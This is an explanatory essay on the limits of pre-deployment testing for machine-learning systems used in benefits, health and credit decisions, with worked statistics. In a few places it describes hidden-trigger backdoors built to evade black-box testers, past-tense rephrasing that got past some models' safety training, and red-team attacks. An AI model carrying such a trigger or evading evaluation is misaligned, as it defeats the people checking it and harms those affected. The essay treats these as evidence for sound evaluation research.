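# Is Testing Before Deployment Enough? Machine Learning Systems in High-Stakes Organisational Decisions

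## What is tested before deployment, and what would count as enough

Machine learning systems are computer programs that take their behaviour from patterns in past data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use them to find patients who may be getting worse, banks to decide who may borrow, employers to sort applications, and public agencies to look for fraud. Many of these uses involve high-stakes organisational decisions, which seriously affect someone's health, income, liberty or safety, or the organisation's own survival.

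Before such a system goes into use, somebody normally runs it on sample cases and checks the answers. Software engineers call this behavioural testing, or black-box testing, because the tester chooses inputs and judges outputs without looking at how the program works inside. The tester may work for the provider, which builds the system, or for the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Testers have little choice but to use this method with the largest models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, explains that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. The case for deploying a system therefore rests largely on how it behaved in tests.

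### Models, systems and workflows

A model's output can reach a decision in several ways. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. New claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives, and DWP paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024/25. The score is the probability that a request is fraudulent, according to DWP's public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The legal magazine Counsel reports that a score above a threshold triggers a referral, after which a DWP employee reviews the evidence and approves or declines the request. In November 2026 DWP was testing another model to select Universal Credit claims for review, with staff again making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

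Other systems produce a recommendation, such as a shortlist of applicants that a manager can accept or change. In an automatic decision, the output takes effect without anyone reviewing it. One process can combine these forms. DWP states that its advances model makes no automated decisions, because a person decides every referred request, but when it reports payment delays it compares those requests with others that go through automatically. A request with a low score may therefore be paid without an official looking at it.

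An agent can use software on its own to look up records, send messages or issue payments. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists failures that come with this autonomy, such as processing the wrong refund or reporting an action that never took place.

Singapore AISI separates the model, the core engine, from the system, which is the whole product, including data sources, filters and tools. The workflow around the system consists of the staff who see the outputs, the time they have, the instructions they follow and the route for appeals. At DWP, staff do not see the risk score or know that a model made the referral, and control cases are mixed in, so a reviewer cannot simply defer to the model. No test of the model alone could pick up this design choice. If another agency used the same model but printed the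 score at the top of the file, its rate of wrongly refused requests could be quite different.

Running stored claims through the model tests only the model. Testing the system requires connecting the model to the live data feed, with thresholds and filters in place, and testing the workflow requires observing what staff do with the outputs. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* sets out a sequence of studies for this in medicine. External validation checks whether a finished model still works on new patients, at new institutions or in later periods. Running the model alongside care without showing clinicians its output also checks whether the required data arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts make it impractical. Only a study in which clinicians see the output can establish whether they act differently and whether patients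 do better. A provider can rarely carry out that last study for a deployer. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that evidence of general capability does not establish whether the deployer's workflow preserves the conditions of the test.

### The main tests

Take a benefits agency, invented but similar in outline to DWP, that screens 500,000 claims a year. Its model scores each claim for risk of fraud. The agency holds payment on claims above a threshold until an officer has reviewed them, and pays the rest automatically. Before deployment it ran the model on 1,000 past claims whose true status investigators had established, and found no severe error. A severe error here means an output that, if staff acted on it, would wrongly stop the payments of a household with no other income. The model did make lesser errors:

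| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, is 15 of 20, or 75%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 15 of 50, or 30%. If the year resembles the test, the agency will hold 25,000 payments, 17,500 of them to honest people. Positive predictive value also depends on how common fraud is. If there were half as much fraud and the model still flagged the same share of each type of claim, positive predictive value would drop from 30% to about 17.5%.

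The AUC (area under the curve) summarises the scores across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. The 20 fraudulent and 980 honest claims form 19,600 pairs, and with an AUC of 0.90 the fraudulent claim would score higher in 17,640 of them. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores separate fraudulent from honest claims no better than tossing a coin. Because the AUC does not depend on any one threshold, it does not show how many people the agency will flag.

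Organisations sometimes publish none of these figures. DWP reports that its model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group, which in effect compares positive predictive value with the underlying rate of fraud. Calculating sensitivity from that ratio also requires the share of requests the model flags, and DWP withholds the scale of the model's use. In the table the ratio is fifteen (30% against 2%), and a model that flags 5% of claims at that ratio catches 75% of the fraud. At a ratio of three, a model that flags the same share would catch 15%.

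The agency's check is a held-out test, which uses cases that the developers set aside from the training data. It requires few resources and gives a clear number. But held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training cases and share their gaps, so the result can be too favourable under distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from those in the test. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing many models. It helps a buyer compare products but may have little to do with the buyer's own work. Singapore AISI gives the example of a medical documentation system, where evaluators should use summaries of consultations instead of multiple-choice questions.

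A subgroup comparison repeats the measurement for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a group for whom the model works badly. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of a year's live requests, compared how often the model flagged each group and how often staff then confirmed the flag by rejecting the request. DWP divided each group's rate by that of the largest group and treated ratios outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff rejected the flagged requests at equivalent rates. For some age groups, the model flagged more requests but a smaller share of the flags were correct, and DWP decided to retrain the model.

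The assessment covered only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional questions about the others. DWP still concluded that there were minimal concerns of discrimination, relying in part on the human review of each referral. In evidence to MPs quoted in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Amnesty International objected that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The objection seems right for the missing characteristics, because human review may reduce the harm from a biased model but cannot replace a comparison of how the model treats different groups.

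In a stress test, the tester changes or selects inputs to expose a particular weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, an early and influential version for language models. The tester fills in a grid with a row for each ability the task needs, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and a column for each of three types of test. A minimum functionality test consists of simple sentences with known answers, which a template can generate in large numbers. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another, and counts how often it does. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should have a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

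Ribeiro and colleagues applied the grid to sentiment analysis, the task of classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral. They tested commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon and two research models. The commercial products failed on 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Changing a place name altered Google's result in 20.8% of cases. The two research models had been over 91% accurate on held-out sentences containing a negation, but they still failed simple negation tests. A question-answering model, given short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", wrongly named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When the sexes were reversed, it wrongly named the woman 3.2% of the time.

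These models are long out of date, but the experiments on the testers still show that what testers find depends heavily on what they think to look for. A Microsoft team found many unknown bugs in a session of about five hours, even though its product had already been through many rounds of testing and repair. In a controlled comparison, 18 practitioners had two hours each to test the same model. Those without help found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those with a list of abilities to consider found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. Each group had only six people, so the exact numbers mean little, but the gap between the unaided group and the others is large.

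In an adversarial test, someone deliberately tries to make the system misbehave. Companies often use a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result. At the benefits agency, testers might file false claims and adjust the answers until the score falls below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that the outcome varies with the team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds it gets and the tools the model can use. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without those details.

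In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but the staff who make the decisions do not see its outputs. Such a trial can uncover problems that tests on stored data miss. In *The silent trial*, the AUC of a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants fell from 0.90 to 0.50 before its developers corrected the causes. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported the AUC and similar measures, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians had established on site. Since staff do not see the outputs, a silent trial does not test how the system affects their decisions.

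### Enough for which claim?

No level of accuracy is enough for every purpose. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes that institutions prepare a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each consequential claim about a system. The assessor has to justify the evidence required by considering how severe the errors are, who bears them, whether anyone can reverse them and what the alternatives would be. Where feasible, the assessor should decide what evidence is required before testing begins. The assessor may not use a strong result on one point to offset a serious weakness on another. Engineers use a related document called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context.

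Testing is adequate for a claim about a stated use when its results give good reason to believe the claim, with as much certainty as the possible harm calls for. A practical check is whether the system would probably have failed the test if the claim were false. DWP's threefold ratio passes this check for the claim that the model picks out suspect requests better than random selection. It is much weaker evidence that the model accounts for the fall in advance fraud. In a letter to MPs, DWP put the model's direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 rejected requests, and credited its wider set of controls with preventing much more.

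The test must also measure the right thing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues that starts from the claim an evaluation is meant to support. In this framework, an evaluation has construct validity if it measures the property in question. If the "true status" of the agency's 1,000 claims had come from earlier officers' decisions instead of investigations, the test would have measured agreement with those officers, even where they were wrong.

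Three claims about failure need separate evidence. One is about how often the model fails, for instance that it makes a severe error in fewer than one case in 10,000. Held-out tests, subgroup comparisons and silent trials can help test this claim if their cases resemble those in use and there are enough of them. For an error rate this low, 1,000 cases are probably too few.

Another claim is about how badly someone can make the system fail. The agency's 1,000 ordinary claims provide almost no evidence on this, because none came from a person probing for answers that lower the score. In adversarial tests, a successful attack proves that the system can fail in that way, but an unsuccessful one proves only that this attacker did not manage it in the time they had.

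The remaining claim is that the agency knows which failure modes exist, meaning the distinct ways the system can go wrong and the conditions that cause each one. Testing can reveal new failure modes, but it can't show that all of them have been found. When the commercial products in the CheckList study correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the products were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests", not that they were fair.

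Bengio and colleagues conclude more generally that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They call this the evaluation gap and trace it to three limits. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to, because a model can reach correct answers by shortcuts. Second, good benchmark results do not reliably carry over to real use. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Third, testers cannot foresee every failure mode. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get past some models' safety training.

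*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus that the gap exists, but it relies on the same review and adds no measurements. The review covers evidence published before December 2025 on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. A fraud classifier does one task, on forms with fixed fields, for an agency that can later check some of its answers. Those features should make its behaviour easier to forecast, but this has to be tested against evidence from practice.

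## Mathematical results on what a test can prove

The benefits agency found no severe errors when it ran its model on 1,000 past claims. The model may still make severe errors in a year of 500,000 claims, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on how many.

### What a clean test shows

Let p be the share of claims on which the model makes a severe error. The model avoids a severe error on a randomly drawn claim with probability 1 − p, and on all n claims in a test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce a test with no severe errors less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper limit on p is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of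 three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to current AI benchmarks.

For the agency, n is 1,000 and the limit is 0.3%, or 1,500 severe errors a year. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the agency cannot justify promising fewer than 1,500 from the test alone.

By the same formula, the agency would need to test 29,956 claims, about thirty times as many as it used, to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure at least once.

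| Severe error rate | Errors in 500,000 claims | Chance that 1,000 test claims show none | Claims needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | under 0.01% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 90% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 99% | 299,572 |

Suppose the agency wants to claim that severe errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000. A model with exactly that error rate would pass the agency's test nine times in ten. Even a model ten times worse would pass more than a third of the time, so passing is very weak evidence for the claim.

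If the test finds a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises. One severe error in 1,000 claims gives a limit of about 0.47%. Supporting a rate of one in 10,000 would take a test of about 47,000 cases with only one such error. These figures come from the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that also covers tests with failures. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the interval as an acceptance test for buyers who cannot inspect the inside of a vendor's control system. The buyer accepts the system only if the upper limit is below a failure rate chosen in advance.

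Kaur uses the same mathematics to defend testing against people who think benchmarks are close to worthless. A clean result on 299 cases is good evidence against a failure that would occur once in 100 cases, and seven of the eight test sets that Kaur examined are large enough for that. The largest has 2,100 cases, so a clean result on it would be equally good evidence against a failure that would occur once in 701 cases. Comparing products takes more cases: a buyer would need about 3,700 for each product to have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%.

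### When the limit holds

The 3/n limit assumes that the test cases are independent of one another, come from the same mix as the cases in real use, and are marked correctly.

Test sets often contain groups of similar cases. Suppose the agency's 1,000 claims came in groups of ten from workers at the same employer, with the same pay dates and paperwork. If the model handles one claim in a group correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too, so those nine add little evidence. Statisticians allow for this by dividing n by 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the group size and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With g = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 1,000 claims count as about 526 and the limit rises to roughly 0.57%. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the formula is only an approximation, but grouping always makes a clean result less informative.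 GS and colleagues avoid the problem by testing in a simulator, which they reset before every trial with new starting conditions and random noise. An agency that works from stored claims can get close to this by drawing them at random from the whole caseload.

The mix of cases matters especially for errors that can harm only some people. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test claims came from households with no other income. Only those 50 could have produced a severe error, so the test puts an upper limit of 5.8% on the error rate for such households. If a recession then doubled their share of claims from 5% to 10%, the upper limit for the year would rise to about 2,900 severe errors, even if the model stayed the same.

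Kaur points out that finding no failures in one mix of cases places no limit on failures in another unless the tester has some reason to link the two. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two popular sets of harmful requests for testing language models, with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the real queries came mostly from ordinary users, while the test sets are meant to resemble attacks.

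If the people checking the results notice only half of the severe errors, the limit doubles to 0.6%. Checking is also most of the work, because a computer can score 30,000 claims quickly but investigators have to establish the truth about them. Only a flagged claim can lead to a wrongly stopped payment, so to count those errors investigators need to check only the flagged claims, about 1,500 of the 30,000 at the rate in the original test. Fraud that the model misses could be in any of the other 28,500, so this shortcut doesn't work for measuring it.

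### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers encountered these limits decades ago. An often-quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that nobody can show that complex software meets this requirement. They consider the figure itself reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

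In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long a test would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for ten billion hours on average before it failed. With one copy on test, engineers would wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

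Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the required testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers repaired a program each time it failed. Its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so one cannot assume that evidence from before the repair still applies. The same caution applies to a machine learning model retrained after a test.

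Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version failed once in a million inputs, and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. A second fraud model trained on the same past decisions would probably share many of the first one's mistakes.

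Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even. Even odds of a billion clean hours require a billion clean hours of testing. If we count claims instead of hours, the agency's 1,000 clean claims give only a 0.2% chance that the next 500,000 will all be clean.

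An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program can do better, so Littlewood and Strigini examine where such reasons might come from:

- **Track record.** If a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Nine successes out of nine still leave a one-in-eleven chance of failure.
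- **Models of the parts.** Engineers can calculate the reliability of a whole system from that of its components, but the calculation assumes that the design is correct, and design faults are the main worry in software.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can contain mistakes. Even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world.
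- **Small changes to a trusted design.** These help when the parts interact in simple ways. In some large systems, however, a repair eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good.

They would accept all of this evidence and recommend combining it with test results. But they expect the combination to support only slightly stronger claims, still far short of one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that engineers can choose between design methods at such low failure rates only by extrapolation or by reasoning that no experiment can check.

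Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design the wider system so that it doesn't need such extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines of the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection as well. The benefits agency could apply the same idea by making an emergency payment to any household whose benefits it puts on hold. Wrong flags would then do less harm, so the agency could tolerate a higher rate of them.

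Some later writers read the original paper as setting a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and say that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the test set-up and the marking were right. They also complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false.

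Testing for the required reliability is easier for most organisational decisions than for flight software. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so a low failure rate per hour requires a much lower one per input. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a day, and a tester could check each input in a tenth of a second, testing even to their target would take only 1.3 years. The agency's model handles far more than one claim a day, but the agency needs a much less demanding guarantee. It can test for a rate of one severe error in 10,000 claims if it is willing to pay for the marking.

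### Conditions rare in tests and common in use

A larger test helps much less if the failures depend on something that the test cases seldom contain. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) studies an extreme version of this problem, in which a tester has to estimate a model's risk in real use without knowing which of two models it is. One is safe, and the other gives the same outputs except when an input meets a hidden condition that makes it behave badly. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly.

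For a passive tester, who draws test cases at random, Srivastava proves that the expected error of any estimate is, in the worst case, at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. Suppose that the agency brings in a new type of claim after the test, and that the model gets every one of these claims wrong and all others right:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of test cases | 1,000 |
| ε | Chance that a test case meets the condition | 0.0001 |
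| δ | Chance that a case in use meets it | 0.2 |
| L | Difference in average loss between cases that meet the condition and cases that do not, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 1 |

The proof starts with the chance that the test misses the condition altogether, which is (1 − ε)ᵐ, or 90.5% here. When that happens, the safe and unsafe models produce identical results, although their true risks differ by δL, or 20 percentage points. Any estimate must then be off by at least half that difference for one of the two models. If a coin toss decides which model the agency has, the estimate will be off by that much or more at least half the time. Multiplying the two halves gives the factor of one quarter, so the bound is ¼ × 0.20 × 0.905, or about 4.5 percentage points. No statistical method can remove this error, because the test results do not contain the information needed to tell the models apart.

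The bound falls to 1.8 points with 10,000 test cases and to about 0.25 with 30,000. Changing where the cases come from would require far fewer of them. If the agency sampled from current claims, where one in five is of the new type, 14 claims would give it a better than 95% chance of including at least one of that type. A silent trial draws on live cases in this way, and deployment simulation, which replays past real use through a new model, has a similar aim.

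Srivastava also proves that a tester who can inspect the model's internal workings can estimate the risk accurately, given a good enough probe for the hidden condition. But this tester also receives cases from real use, which the passive tester does not, so the comparison is uneven. Given such cases, someone who sees only outputs could measure the average loss directly. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result behind Srivastava's own calculation, shows that 738 correctly marked cases would be enough to estimate this loss to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

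When the tester can choose the inputs, Srivastava's minimum error becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.002 percentage points with the same numbers. The bound no longer contains δ because the proof hides the condition by scattering the triggering inputs at random, so that any input the tester picks has the same small chance, ε, of being one. On average, the triggering inputs are then equally rare in use, and a model that fails on one case in 10,000 adds little risk. The bound is the highest minimum error this proof can establish, and it does not guarantee that a tester who chooses inputs will do well.

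Srivastava uses cryptography to defeat such a tester on a large scale. The model contains a check that recognises inputs made with a secret key, and whoever controls the deployment supplies such inputs every time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester without the key has almost no chance of finding one. This would be sabotage, and few benefits agencies need to worry that their own fraud model has been sabotaged.

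Well-chosen inputs can provide as much evidence as thousands of random ones. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The campaign is nine times as likely to find nothing with a safe model as with an unsafe one. A random test would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But someone has to measure the campaign's two success rates on models already known to be unsafe or safe. And if an attacker sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, they count as one trial.

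Srivastava's theorems concern the worst case. They prove that models exist that would defeat the tester, but Srivastava states that they do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The passive result assumes that the unsafe model gives no sign of trouble on any input outside the hidden condition. An ordinary fraud model adds up evidence from many features of a claim, so if it gets one kind of claim badly wrong, it will often give slightly odd scores to similar claims, which may give a tester some warning.

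### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, use near misses to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in a test. They first measure the probability that the model's answer to each query in a sample shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000, a single test will almost certainly record a success, even though the probability of failure is 0.0001.

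They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores. For each, they estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high. When they plot the logarithm of that share against the score, the points tend to lie near a straight line. They fit the line by least squares and extend it to rarer queries. Their forecast for the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 queries is the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed.

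This example uses invented numbers and only two points. Suppose one query in 100 makes the model fail with a probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one query in 1,000 with a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore make the model fail about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

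The straight line has some support in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest values from many distributions tend towards one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line. Jones and colleagues support the choice of this pattern with an analogy to how language models improve during training and with the fit to their data, but they do not prove that it must hold.

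A test of the method used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The first method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. If the average error and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of how often queries would exceed a given danger level were more accurate, typically off by a factor of about six.

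That may be accurate enough to warn a developer that trouble is likely, but is a poor basis for promising a particular failure rate. Jones and colleagues also assumed the test queries and later queries come from the same source, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

To measure the probabilities, a tester may have to sample many answers to each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way to estimate them and uses the results to forecast risk on unseen queries. Its data consisted of 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases of each, split at random. Versions of the same request could therefore appear on both sides of the split, which makes the forecast easier than it would be for new kinds of request.

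An independent check gave worse results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the forecasting method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models tested, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

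Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several causes. Ten scores from a small sample depend heavily on chance, which tends to make the forecast too high. The true curve may also bend away from the line in either direction. The dangerous error comes from a rare kind of input that appears in use but not in the test. If the model's behaviour on common inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour on that kind, no forecasting method can make up for the missing cases. They therefore suggest retraining the model so that its worst scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs a large set of inputs of the kinds expected in use, and they tried it only on models much smaller than the leading ones.

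Jones and colleagues tested only language models, but the agency could try something similar with its fraud scores. It would take the honest households with no other income, find the ten whose scores came closest to the threshold, and use those scores to estimate how many such households would cross it in a full year. The forecast would apply only to households like those in the test. If a new type of claim arrived the following month, the agency would have to collect new cases.

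## Laboratory experiments in which equal test scores hide different behaviour

Srivastava's proof relies on a model constructed to defeat the tester, but ordinary training can unintentionally produce a milder version of the same problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification and identify it as a major reason why models disappoint in use. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out cases. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the model's starting values, then determine which one the developer gets.

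### One training procedure, many models

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, usually changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. They checked that the models scored similarly on held-out cases, then compared them on stress tests. If all the models had got worse by the same amount, the likely cause would have been a flaw in the training data. For example, some skin cancer models learned to rely on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. If the models' stress test results differ, the training data did not determine which pattern they would learn.

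In one medical example, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to read hospital records in six-hour blocks and estimate a patient's risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within the next 48 hours. They used five random seeds for each of three network designs. The data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All 15 models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases the model detects.

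The stress test measured how much the model relied on the time of day. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Hospitals take most creatinine samples routinely at night and in the morning, so an afternoon sample more often means that staff were worried about the patient. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours, but its rate among sampled patients was 6.2% between midnight and 6 a.m. and 8.8% between noon and 6 p.m. A model could therefore use the time of day as a sign of staff concern. D'Amour and colleagues tested for this by shifting the recorded times by a fixed number of hours and leaving the medical values unchanged. In another version, they also deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

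Average scores changed little. On records from midnight to 6 a.m., the gap between the best and worst of the 15 models grew from 1.21 to 1.96 points after both changes. D'Amour and colleagues also compared the individual decisions of two models that differed only in their seed. When they moved early-morning records to the afternoon, one model changed 1,400 decisions from "at risk" to "not at risk" and the other changed 1,206, but only 423 of these decisions were the same. The models changed 394 and 764 decisions from "not at risk" to "at risk", with 103 in common. Each model changed only about 0.5% to 0.6% of its decisions on the roughly 333,000 early-morning samples in the test set, but which patients lost their warning depended largely on the seed.

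A model trained without the time of day was slightly more accurate than all the others, with a score of 36.8. But it could still infer the time of day from the remaining data with 85% accuracy, so deleting the field had not removed the information.

The same pattern appeared in image recognition, where 50 copies of a model had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones, and copies that did well with one kind of damage did not reliably do well with another. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. This evidence is weaker because only 287 images came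 from that type of camera.

A larger held-out test would not have separated these models, because they perform alike on cases from the original source. A stress test can separate them, but its result applies only to the model tested. DWP would therefore need to repeat any stress tests after retraining its advances model, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

### Changes in coding and thresholds

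*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of tests for a model about to go into use. One test changes how the data describe a person, and another moves the decision threshold. Both measure the flip rate, which is the share of people whose yes-or-no decision changes as a result.

Three common types of model, trained on records of 10,000 invented patients, had nearly identical AUCs, between 0.955 and 0.963. However, small changes to the inputs flipped an average of 6.4% of decisions for boosted decision trees, 2.7% for logistic regression and 1.9% for a random forest, a threefold difference in stability that a buyer comparing only the AUCs would have missed.

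They then tested boosted trees on real data:

| Outcome predicted | Test cases | AUC | Average flips from input changes | Most flips at any threshold tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission, 1999–2008 | 19,899 | 0.636 | 0.04% | 49.1% |
| Heart disease, 2024 telephone survey | 8,978 | 0.767 | 3.6% | 64.2% |
| Diabetes, 2023 survey | 5,423 | 0.839 | 1.7% | 32.5% |
| Cardiovascular disease, 2024 survey | 1,950 | 0.836 | 1.1% | 22.5% |
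| Diabetes, 2021–2023 survey with laboratory tests | 820 | 0.964 | 2.7% | 9.8% |
| Credit risk, Germany | 200 | 0.655 | 0.9% | 88.5% |
| Heart disease, 1989 | 61 | 0.867 | 7.8% | 34.4% |

In two further datasets on personal income, input changes flipped 1.2% and 2.1% of decisions, and threshold changes up to 33.9% and 39.4%.

The threshold figures are less alarming than they seem because they cover large changes in the threshold. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared 17 thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90 with a threshold of 0.50 and reported the largest difference. A hospital that cut its threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 would expect to flag many more patients. With the invented patients, moving the threshold by five percentage points changed only about 2% of decisions. In each of the six real clinical datasets, at most 15% of patients scored within five points of the threshold, so a shift of that size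 could have changed at most 15% of decisions.

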